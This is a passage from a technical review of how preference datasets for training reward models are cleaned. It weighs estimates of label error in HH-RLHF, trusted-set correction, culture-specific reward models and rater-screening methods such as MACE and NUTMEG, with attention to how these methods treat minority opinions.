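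Shared taste can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o was also the AI judge for cleaning, with the same scoring instructions, yet models trained on data it had cleaned by dropping pairs did not always do well when it compared them. Their win-tie rates were 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 67.5% on UltraFeedback, but only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 50 HH-RLHF prompts.

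The prompt-selection results suggest that much of the gain from cleaning is largely unrelated to wrong labels. Keeping a varied set of about 6,000 prompts achieved 60% of the majority vote's gain on HH-RLHF, 40% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 53% on HelpSteer2, though it lowered the score on UltraFeedback. Prompt selection can't single out dissenters because it doesn't use their choices, but it could still remove whole subjects that matter to a minority.

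None of the tests measured how cleaning affected different groups of people. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They also note that the benchmark can't measure how many flagged labels were errors, because it has no set of labels known to be right or wrong.

### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF differ widely because they measure different things. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags an item when a classifier's prediction conflicts strongly enough with the item's label. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items, so they put the error rate at 39%.

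The number of items is twice the number of training pairs, which implies that the researchers counted each response separately, as either chosen or rejected. A classifier that labels single responses this way judges each one without seeing the other response in the pair. If both responses are good, the rejected one looks mislabeled, and if both are bad, the chosen one does. Suppose the two responses are independent draws from the same quality distribution, raters always choose the better one, and the classifier can tell perfectly whether a response is above the median. In half of all pairs, both responses will fall on the same side of the median, and the classifier will contradict one of the two labels. It will therefore contradict 25% of all labels even though none is wrong.

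Pan and colleagues use the estimate to set the share of labels that their training method, SelectiveRM, ignores. The method leaves out the labels that conflict most with the scores of similar responses. It worked well at ignoring labels that the researchers had reversed themselves in three other datasets. On HH-RLHF, it would leave out 39% of the labels, including many that are correct or reflect an unusual taste.

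Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that are clearly wrong. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model one of these neighbours with its label and measured how this changed the probability the model gave to the rater's choice on the original pair. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme average changes, relative to their neighbours. These included choices that the neighbours' labels made much less likely and choices to which the model had given a very low probability from the start.

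Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed 3,873 wrong labels, or 2.4% of the dataset. In an example from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks about driving. One response recommends a bus or a taxi, but the rater preferred the other, which suggests trying to drive first.

The 2.4% includes only errors found in a search that started with 5.3% of the pairs. When Song and colleagues ran Gemini on randomly chosen pairs, it marked the label wrong in 14.9% of one sample and 19.7% of a smaller one. If those rates held throughout HH-RLHF, the dataset would contain roughly 24,000 to 32,000 wrong labels.

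| Estimate | What counts as an error | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A classifier contradicts a response's "chosen" or "rejected" label | 39% |
| Song and colleagues, confirmed | Gemini calls the label objectively wrong, after a search of flagged pairs | 2.4% |
| Song and colleagues, random samples | Gemini calls the label objectively wrong | 15–20% |

Even this narrower definition requires judgment. Gemini's instructions were to ignore toss-ups that depend on subjective preference, which should keep many sincere differences of taste from being marked as errors. But the instructions also included "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline to apply. A rater who thinks chatbots refuse too much could therefore be marked wrong for preferring a frank answer.

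Other AI models often disagreed with Gemini. Song and colleagues had Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 448 comparisons from the test data. Gemini found an error in 38% of them, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two models agreed on only 60% to 68% of the comparisons. Gemini confirmed 191 wrong labels in total, but all three models agreed on just 38, which are a much safer basis for changing labels.

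Song and colleagues also found that a model trained on all the data did not learn the confirmed errors. It preferred the rater's choice on 41% of them, compared with 71% in a clean sample. They take this as evidence that the labels are contradictions, but a model that follows the majority will also fail to learn a sincere minority's labels.

### Repairing labels after arbitration

Flipping labels did better here than in most of PrefCleanBench's tests, probably because Gemini had checked each case. Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 labels and dropped 974 pairs in which they considered both labels wrong, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. Its accuracy on the original test labels was 68.96%, up from 68.45% without cleaning. Dropping all the confirmed errors gave 68.76%, and dropping nearly all the flagged pairs without consulting Gemini gave 68.79%.

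These gains are small, and a second run of the repaired version reached only 68.55%. Results were more consistent on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. In a further experiment, the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each dataset. Every repaired run beat every uncleaned run on those pairs, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Since Gemini supplied both the repairs and the labels used for scoring, this mainly shows that the model learned to agree with Gemini.

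To protect unusual prompts from deletion, the researchers calculated how often each pair appears among other pairs' nearest neighbours and never dropped the most isolated 1.5%. This helps preserve rare subjects but not rare opinions on common subjects, because a minority rater's label on a popular question has many neighbours with conflicting labels.

### CleanRM and the trusted set

A developer can also define errors by example, with a small set of labels that are assumed to be right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper from the group behind SelectiveRM, use such a set to estimate how unreliable the rest of the data are. They work with ratings of single responses as good (1) or bad (0) instead of comparisons. For each response, a small neural network estimates two error rates. One is the chance that raters mark a good response as bad, and the other is the chance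 that they mark a bad response as good. The observed rating then becomes:

corrected rating = (observed rating − chance of bad marked good) / (1 − chance of good marked bad − chance of bad marked good)

If raters call 20% of good responses bad and 20% of bad responses good, a rating of good is corrected to 1.33 and a rating of bad to −0.33. A truly good response is rated good 80% of the time, so its corrected ratings average 1. CleanRM adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected ratings match the trusted ones on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a loss that applies the same correction.

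The researchers tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 5% of the training ratings as the trusted set and added artificial errors to the rest. They then measured how much of the variation in the test ratings each reward model explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, CleanRM scored 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the best of 20 other correction methods and −0.19 for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the corresponding scores were 0.80, 0.77 and 0.65. Language models trained with CleanRM's rewards also scored higher on three safety tests.

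In these experiments, "clean" means the dataset's original ratings, before the researchers corrupted them. Outside an experiment, somebody has to choose the trusted labels. Pan and colleagues suggest using expert audits or asking several people the same question.

In the researchers' example, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They say that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more. Yet they suppose that the "true preference" is for the practical response, and treat raters who value emotional support as a source of noise.

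Suppose the trusted set always marks empathetic responses as bad, while 20% of ordinary raters mark them as good. CleanRM then estimates a 20% chance that a bad response is marked good. A rating of good stays at 1, a rating of bad becomes −0.25, and the corrected average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0, which erases the preference for empathy. If the trusted set instead contained the same 80/20 mix as the ordinary ratings, there would be no difference to correct.

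The people who supply the trusted labels therefore decide which values remain in the data, just as the author of an answer key does when testing raters. For questions of taste, using the majority view of several raters as the trusted label would repeat the problem with HelpSteer2's filter. A developer who wants to keep minority preferences would need to include minority raters in the trusted set and keep their individual answers.

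### Keeping the labels that a reward model gets wrong

A negative margin can also help a developer find minority preferences to learn from. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings of chatbot responses in PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

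They begin with a general reward model and run it on one country's labels. If the model already gives the rater's choice at least a 50% chance, they drop the label, because it has little to teach. They keep the labels that the model gets wrong, which PrefCleanBench's rules would tend to treat as errors. They then weight each remaining label by how badly the model missed it:

weight = exp(margin / β), up to a maximum of 1

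With β = 1, a label with a margin of −0.1 has a weight of 0.90, while margins of −1.39 and −4.6 give weights of 0.25 and 0.01. The method therefore protects a minority's mild dissent much better than its strongest dissent. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreements are more likely to reflect subtle cultural differences, while extreme ones may be mistakes or undesirable views.

The table shows how often each version agreed with new raters from the same country, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the test pairs on which the general model disagreed with the rater:

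| Training on the country's labels | All test pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% |
| All labels, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing. The model was trained only on examples that the general model got wrong, so it learned to reverse many of the general model's correct choices. Adding the weights prevented this. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but it used a looser cutoff of 70%, which lets in labels that the general model mildly agrees with. On the distinctive pairs, it did barely better than ordinary training on all the labels. The untuned version's overall accuracy was less than a point lower, and it agreed with the country's raters on far more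 of those pairs, so it seems the better choice for representing a minority.

The choice of labels mattered, not just the smaller amount of data. With the same weights, the filter reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. The benefit didn't carry over to Tülu 3, a larger reward model, where the weights alone gave 63.0%, ordinary training 62.9%, and the tuned combination 61.8%.

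Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models with national survey results in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions about world affairs. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7, where 100 means an identical spread of answers. Scores rose in Chile, Mexico and Canada and fell slightly in Australia. GlobalOpinionQA has no South African data. The researchers left out Israel and New Zealand because, they say, ordinary training had done better there on PRISM, so the average probably overstates the method's benefit.

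The researchers warn that disagreement with a general model is only a convenient measure and doesn't prove that a cultural value is authentic. Each country also has its own minorities, and all the PRISM data the study used were in English, even for countries such as Chile and Mexico.

Keeping only the surprising labels also raises the share of careless ones. Suppose a fifth of a country's raters label at random, the rest choose each response as often as the general model predicts, and the model gives the favoured response an 80% chance in every pair. The random raters supply 20% of all labels but 38% of those that pass the filter. The weights don't help in this example, because every surprising label has the same margin. A developer would need to screen the raters first with repeated pairs or factual questions.

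## An experiment on keeping or filtering disagreement

In PrefCleanBench, dropping suspicious labels often raised the trained model's score. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers handled disagreement in one set of human ratings in five different ways and trained models on each version. The models became least toxic when the researchers kept every rating.

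### Five versions of the same ratings

The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They included 549 women and 510 men, 748 White and 138 Black participants, and 587 people on the liberal side of the political scale and 208 on the conservative side. Each person read five AI responses to prompts about gender and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped, and helpful. An uncensored chatbot wrote the responses, and for some it was told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each of the 1,761 responses received about three ratings per question, and raters disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of responses.

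Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven uncensored models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average reduction in this score from before the training. The middle column shows how much rating data was available for each version, calculated from the study's totals.

| Version of the data | Data available | Reduction in toxicity |
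|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| Ratings averaged for each response | 1,761 responses | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 responses | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer, chosen at random | 1,761 responses | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 240 to 270 responses | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which majority votes and consensus filters suppress.

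None of the five versions removed a rater. The consensus version dropped responses that divided people, much as NVIDIA's filter dropped divided tasks, and the others changed only how the ratings on each response were combined. The researchers had already removed about a quarter of their recruits because they failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes or gave suspiciously uniform answers. "All ratings kept" therefore means all ratings from people who passed these checks, so the experiment is not evidence against removing careless raters.

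### Data size and tied votes

The consensus result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Ali and colleagues note that this version has fewer examples, but they don't report how many training pairs any version produced. Both responses in a pair have to pass the filter. If 15% of responses pass, each independently of the others, only about 2% of the possible pairs remain. A model trained on so few pairs may barely change, even if the labels are good. The researchers gave each demographic group the same number of ratings in another experiment, but in this one they did not include a random sample of the same size as the consensus set.

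Averaging, majority vote and random choice all start from the same 1,761 responses, which makes them easier to compare. Majority vote did hardly better than random choice, probably because ties were common and the researchers broke them at random. When a response has two raters, every disagreement is a tie. Three raters also tie if they all give different answers, which would happen 48% of the time if each picked one of the five options at random. The comparison is therefore a weak test of what happens when a clear majority overrules a minority.

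Averaging may have done better simply because it reduces noise. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.38 among the women and 0.38 among the men. Suppose that 38% of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses, the rest comes from differences between raters, and both are normally distributed. One rating per response then has a 71% chance of ranking two responses as the average person would, and an average of three ratings has an 80% chance.

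Averaging lets a dissenting rating affect the result. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3, while the majority vote is 1. The average hides the disagreement, but keeping every rating separate lowered toxicity by only 0.013 more than averaging did. Most of the benefit seems to come from using everyone's ratings to estimate the average opinion.

### Ratings turned into preferences

Each training pair consisted of a response with a better rating and one with a worse rating, but Ali and colleagues explain little about how they matched the two. The two ratings can rarely have come from the same person, because each participant saw five responses drawn at random from a pool that held at most about five responses to any one prompt. Only around 2% of participants would have seen two responses to the same prompt.

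Comparing different people's ratings can produce a preference that nobody holds. Suppose a strict rater gives a mildly rude reply a 4 for toxicity, and a lenient rater gives a threat a 3. A model trained on this pair learns to prefer the threat, although both raters would have chosen the rude reply if they had seen the two together. In a direct comparison, a rater's general strictness affects both replies equally, so it cancels out. Averaging over several raters reduces the effect of differences in strictness, which is another reason averaging could beat random choice without preserving any minority's values.

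Ali and colleagues cite work by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) in which reward models learned more easily from five-point ratings than from pairwise preferences, so ratings aren't inferior in general. But no single person chose a label assembled from two people's ratings, so a developer can't use it to calculate a rater's infit or reliability. The raters here also judged toxicity using the researchers' definition, whereas a preference label usually reflects a rater's overall choice.

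### Toxicity according to one AI judge

GPT-4o-mini scored responses using nearly the same definition of toxicity as the raters. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. This reasonably supports using it to measure toxicity, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent the raters' views better. If some raters sincerely consider blunt language harmless, a model that learned their view would probably get a worse toxicity score, and a majority vote that outvoted them could improve the score.

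The size of the differences is also uncertain. Ali and colleagues plot confidence intervals for the five results without printing the numbers. They report that keeping all ratings beat random choice and the consensus-based methods, but performed about as well as averaging. The gap between keeping all ratings and majority vote was 0.084, and another difference of that size elsewhere in the study had a p-value of 0.022. If the two comparisons were equally precise, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.01 to 0.16. The intervals for the two methods would overlap slightly, at roughly 0.19 to 0.29 for keeping all ratings and 0.11 to 0.21 for majority vote, even though the difference was statistically significant. Keeping all ratings probably did reduce toxicity more than majority vote, but the headline figure of 53% could be far too high or too low.

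### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini judged responses emotionally aware 4.9 percentage points more often when models were trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and 4.6 points more often when the ratings came from White rather than Black participants. All three differences were statistically significant, but each was smaller than the gap between keeping all ratings and using majority vote.

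Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness correctly. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did. Training on ratings from people who already find a response emotionally aware should change it less. The groups may also mean different things by the term, but we can't tell from this study because they never judged the trained models.

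Demographic groups are also a poor substitute for minority raters. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, so members of the same group often disagreed, and a rater could be in the minority within any of these groups.

### Sorting minority labels by hand

An earlier study, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024), examined the dissenting labels themselves in two collections of social media posts labeled for sexism. In one collection, five raters labeled each post as sexist or not sexist. In the other, three raters per post chose from 11 detailed categories of sexism. An expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen disputed posts from each collection, judging the minority label valid if the expert could explain and justify the reasoning behind it, and noise if it seemed arbitrary or mistaken.

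The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid in the first collection and 76% in the second, each with a margin of error of eight or nine points. GPT-3.5, asked the same question, matched the expert's verdict 87% of the time. A program that called every label valid would already have matched it 69% to 76% of the time.

If these shares are right, deleting every minority label would remove two or three defensible labels for each mistake. But a label can be defensible even if the rater chose it without reading the post. Many disputes were over compliments, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, that people could reasonably call either sexist or harmless, so a coin flip would always produce a valid label. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing random labels in with the real ones, without telling the expert which were which. If the expert had called 60% of the random labels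 valid, 69% for the real ones would be weak evidence that raters had read the posts.

The sorting could also count a sincere opinion as noise. One rater labeled the statement "Ugly women don't count" as not sexist, and the expert marked this label as noise. The rater may have been careless, or may have defined sexism much more narrowly than the expert did. In the collection with 11 categories, most valid disagreements arose because several categories fit the post and raters had to pick one. Raters with the same values can disagree in this way, as they can in many HelpSteer2 disputes.

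Pandya and colleagues also trained classifiers on the least popular label for each post, and found that this exaggerates dissent. In the first collection, using these labels raised the share of posts labeled sexist only from 31% to 34%, but a classifier trained on them classified 49% of posts as sexist, compared with 28% for one trained on majority labels. Giving priority to dissenting labels can distort a model as much as removing them does.

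### A more decisive test

Neither study shows what happens when a developer removes raters. An experiment could test this using direct comparisons from identified raters. The raters would first answer a questionnaire about their values, so that the researchers could group them without using their preference labels. The researchers would then replace the choices of a few randomly selected raters with coin flips, so that they knew for certain which raters were careless.

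The pairs would need to include both factual questions and contested subjects, with responses that differ on the values at stake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, based on a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, reports that the responses in preference datasets are usually too alike to reveal how much people's preferences vary. It recommends generating deliberately dissimilar ones.

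The researchers would build three training sets, each without a fifth of the raters:

| Training set | Raters removed |
|---|---|
| Control | A fifth chosen by lot |
| Agreement rule | The fifth with the highest infit |
| Self-checks | The fifth with the worst results on swapped repeats and factual questions |

The researchers would fix the rules before seeing any results. They could collect ten labels per pair and draw four from the raters who remain after screening. Every set would then contain the same pairs and the same number of labels, unlike the consensus version in the 2025 experiment. Training several reward models on each set, with different random seeds, would show how much the results vary by chance.

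New labels from every group, including the removed raters, would provide the main outcome. Accuracy alone could miss the harm. If a fifth of the raters are like C, the dissenter on contested pairs, and the rest are like A, removing C's group raises the favoured response's chance on those pairs from 68% to 80%, but the model picks the same response either way. The average loss on new labels reveals the difference:

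| Raters removed | Loss on A's contested pairs | Loss on C's contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth chosen by lot | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| C's group | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The removal helps A slightly and hurts C a lot. A single average across everyone could hide this difference, especially if the test set contained few people like C or had already been screened by the same rule.

Removing coin flippers would raise the loss on their labels too, so the researchers would need to report results for the planted careless raters separately from the minority groups. They could also train a model on only the removed raters' labels. This model could not predict a coin flipper's new choices better than chance, but it could learn C's preferences. A rater who always picks the longer response would also be predictable, so the factual questions are still necessary.

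Finally, people from each group would compare responses from language models trained with the three reward models, without knowing which was which. If the agreement rule did better than the control among majority raters but worse among minority raters, its gain would have come at least partly from removing the minority's influence. If the self-checks produced the same gain among majority raters without a loss among minority raters, there would be little reason to use the agreement rule.

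## Screening raters within groups

Agreement rules penalize rater C, who reverses the shared scale on contested pairs, because they compare C with a pool that mostly holds the opposite view. A developer could instead compare C with people who share C's background or opinions. NUTMEG, a 2025 method, screens raters this way. It extends two older models that assume every item has one true label.

### One true label per item

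Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where many entries may be wrong. Their model gives each rater a table that lists, for each possible true answer, the probability that the rater gives each response. Expectation-maximization, the alternating procedure that RE-PO later adopted, estimates the tables and the true answers together.

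Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first answers yes and the others answer no, the odds in favour of yes are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1. Yes has an 80% chance of being true, even though two of the three raters answered no. If a rater is wrong more than half the time, each of their answers counts as evidence for the opposite answer, as with negative trust.

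*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) uses a simpler model of error. It assumes that on each item, a rater either tries and always gives the true label, or doesn't try and answers from habit. The habit might be to answer at random or always pick the first option, but it can't depend on the item. A rater's competence is the chance that they try. On three language tasks with expert answer keys, competence estimates from the best version of MACE correlated with raters' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other raters.

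MACE works less well on matters of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified careless raters. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the checks had marked 19 people as careless. Removing the people with the lowest MACE competence scores separated careless raters from careful ones better than removing nobody, but only while the number removed stayed below about a tenth of the pool. In the other, a survey of 207 online workers about their jobs, MACE never did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of the raters there moved the average answers away from those of the careful raters.

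### A true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep MACE's structure but give each group of raters its own true labels. Their model assumes that the data arise in three steps:

1. Each item has a true label for each group, and every label is equally likely beforehand.
2. For each item, a rater answers in earnest with a probability equal to their competence.
3. A rater who answers in earnest gives their own group's true label. A rater who doesn't picks a label from habit.

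This gives:

chance of a label = competence × (1 if it is the group's true label, otherwise 0) + (1 − competence) × chance of picking it from habit

The fitting procedure estimates the true labels, competences and habits that best explain the data. Since each rater belongs to one group and the groups' true labels are independent, the calculation splits into a separate part for each group. NUTMEG is therefore equivalent to running MACE on each group separately, apart from a step that fills in labels for items a group never saw.

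The table shows the competence each model would assign to the example raters if C's group contains only people like C, careless answers are random, and each pair has enough labels to establish each group's true label.

| Rater | MACE | NUTMEG |
|---|---|---|
| A, follows the scale | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B, flips a coin | 0 | 0 |
| C, all pairs contested | 0 | 0.60 |
| C, 30% of pairs contested | 0.24 | 0.60 |

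NUTMEG gives C the same score as A. Neither model gives A a perfect score, because neither allows for a careful rater whose choices vary. A picks the favoured response 80% of the time, which both models fit as trying on 60% of pairs and guessing on the rest. A rater who picks it only 60% of the time would have a competence of 0.20, so both models still penalize mild preferences.

### What the simulation found

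Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The raters chose between two labels for each of 500 items. Each item received five ratings, so a rater supplied about 17 on average. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite opinions from none to all, and the average rate of careless answering from zero to 25%.

NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Majority voting, MACE, Dawid and Skene's model and two other methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG didn't, and it recovered the majority's opinions about as well as the other methods. As the rate of careless answering rose to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average.

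The simulated raters matched NUTMEG's assumptions closely. Everyone in a group held the same opinion, the researchers knew who belonged to which group, and careless answers were random. Even so, small groups caused trouble. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and 10% of answers were careless. The table gives the share of items on which NUTMEG recovered the minority's opinion:

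| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of items, so assigning the majority's opinion to the minority would be correct about 80% of the time. With five labels per item, NUTMEG is only five percentage points more accurate than this baseline for a minority of 20%, and it is less accurate than the baseline for a minority of 10%.

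### Politeness and offensiveness ratings

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, in which people rated texts for politeness and offensiveness and reported their age, gender, race and education. They ran NUTMEG separately for each of these four characteristics, then trained a language model with one output per group. They compared the model's predictions with ratings from people who had supplied none of the training data.

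NUTMEG's labels led to significantly better politeness predictions than labels from majority voting or MACE, or the unfiltered labels, when groups were based on age, gender or education, but not when they were based on race. On offensiveness, no method did significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues read some of the offensiveness examples and found many disagreements that demographics didn't explain, such as whether a compliment containing a swear word is offensive.

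The politeness result doesn't isolate the benefit of screening. The models trained on majority votes and MACE labels had a single output, so they made the same prediction for every group. NUTMEG's advantage could come from its separate outputs rather than from discounting careless raters. A majority vote within each group would have been a useful comparison.

### Giving each group a reward function

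Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on labels of single texts, not comparisons. A developer could treat each pair of responses as an item whose label is the better response, but most pairs would have too few labels. With five labels per pair and a minority that makes up 20% of raters, 33% of pairs (0.8⁵) would have no minority label, and another 41% would have exactly one, leaving no other label from the group to compare it with. A typical preference dataset has one label per pair, so NUTMEG could not compare any rater's label with others from the same group.

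The remedy is to replace the separate true labels with a reward function for each group:

chance of choosing X over Y = competence × 1 / (1 + exp(−gap in the group's scores)) + (1 − competence) × 0.5

The 0.5 reflects the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A careful rater can now choose inconsistently, so A and C can both have a competence of 1. But separating carelessness from mild preference requires pairs with a clear winner. If every pair splits 80/20, a competence of 1 with moderate score gaps fits the data as well as a competence of 0.6 with enormous ones. On a pair that splits 99/1 among careful raters, a rater with a competence of 0.6 would pick the favoured response only 79% of the time.

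*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review of the statistics of preference learning, describes another option, which resembles signed trust. It multiplies the gap in scores by each rater's consistency value. If the developer measures the gap on the group's own scale and rules out negative consistency values, C keeps full influence and the model never reverses anyone's labels.

A group's reward function can learn from every prompt its members labeled. If the minority consistently prefers blunt responses to polite ones, labels on a few hundred pairs can reveal this, and the function can then score responses that no minority rater has seen. Suppose 10,000 pairs have one label each, the minority supplies a fifth of the labels, and 30% of the pairs are contested. The minority then supplies about 600 labels on contested pairs. If all 600 concern bluntness, the standard error of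 the minority's score gap is about 0.10, which is small compared with a gap of −1.39. If they are spread evenly over ten unrelated disputes, the standard error for each dispute is about 0.32.

The model should also use labels from all groups to learn the preferences they share. One way is to make each group's score the sum of a shared score and a group adjustment, with a penalty that keeps the adjustment near zero unless the labels support it. Majority labels then help the model learn that the minority prefers true dates to false ones. NUTMEG can't do this when a group has labels of its own, because it estimates each group's true labels separately.

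Pooling works only if the responses differ in ways the groups care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that standard training methods did poorly at learning differing values, even from PRISM's prompts and responses.

### Demographic groups and dissent within them

The most obvious objection is that demographics may explain little of the disagreement between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed harm ratings in PRISM. Women's predicted ratings were 4.2 points lower than men's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates for age groups were all compatible with no effect. Whether the conversation was meant to be about a controversial subject made a bigger difference (6.1 points). Ali and colleagues likewise found only modest agreement on toxicity within demographic groups.

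Ivey and colleagues accept that demographics explain much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They recommend using NUTMEG when there is already reason to think the groups differ. Their offensiveness test suggests that a poor choice of groups does little harm, but their simulations showed that NUTMEG overestimates disagreement between groups when such disagreement is rare.

A good test of whether groups differ is whether a group's reward function predicts new labels from its own members better than a shared function does. Counting how often the groups' verdicts conflict can't establish a difference, because raters from the same population can also conflict often. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the ordinary workers and the experts who labeled MultiPref, and finds that the choice between the two pools changes half of the decisions on individual items. But MultiPref has only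 two raters of each kind per pair of responses. If 80% of people preferred the same response, and a split counted as a tie, two pairs of raters from the same population would reach different verdicts 49% of the time.

A second objection is that NUTMEG still penalizes dissent within a group, because it assumes that all members would give the same label if they tried. If a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men are like C, grouping by gender changes nothing, and C's competence is again 0.24 when 30% of pairs are contested. Grouping can also shift the penalty to other raters. If 60% of the raters from one country are like C and 40% are like A, the labels NUTMEG treats as true for that country match C's, and the raters like A look careless.

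*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, criticises statistical models that treat pluralism as error and researchers' coarse identity categories. It also describes how workers with insecure jobs give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money. A rater who knows that the developer will compare their answers with those of other women, or other Chileans, might give the answers they expect from that group.

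Smaller groups, such as older women with degrees, would disagree less internally but would also supply fewer labels. In the simulation with five labels per item, halving the minority from 20% to 10% of the pool cut accuracy from 85% to 72%. Grouping raters by stated values may work better than adding demographic categories. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that PRISM's 1,500 participants each described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave before they rated any responses. A developer could form groups from those descriptions alone, so the labels being screened would not also define the groups.

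### Groups inferred from behaviour

Most preference datasets don't include such descriptions, so a developer would have to infer the groups from the labels. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, trained models to predict each rater's label for each text, using only the text and a code identifying the rater. They clustered the models' internal representations and afterwards checked whether the clusters matched facts about the raters.

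The best version sorted labels from 784 people, who had judged whether news sentences were biased, into 19 clusters. The clusters were moderately well separated, scoring 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of political views differed from that of the whole dataset by at least 10% in seven clusters, and the mix of education levels did in four. Some clusters combined two characteristics, such as right-leaning and highly educated. But each point in a cluster is one person's response to one text, so a person's labels can fall into several clusters. NUTMEG requires each rater to belong to a single group.

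*MiCRo* (2025) also assigns groups to labels rather than people. It fits several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward function, and uses the prompt to determine each one's weight. This can represent a population with divided preferences without rater identities, but it can't measure any rater's carelessness. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) assigns each rater to a cluster and trains one reward model per cluster, as a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person.

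Inferring groups from pairwise choices requires assumptions about the population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues' more positive result, for two comparisons per rater, relies on such assumptions. For example, a developer may have to assume how many groups exist, which MiCRo treats as a setting.

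Ivey and colleagues suggest combining NUTMEG with inferred groups but didn't test it. A developer who tries this should form the groups with some labels and screen the raters with others. Using the same labels for both would group raters because they agreed, then treat that agreement as evidence of competence. HelpSteer2's filter raised agreement in much the same way by keeping the three ratings closest to each other.

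### Separate weights for each rater

Another approach does away with groups. The developer learns a few basic reward functions from everybody's labels and describes each rater by how much weight they put on each:

rater's score = weight 1 × function 1 + weight 2 × function 2 + ...

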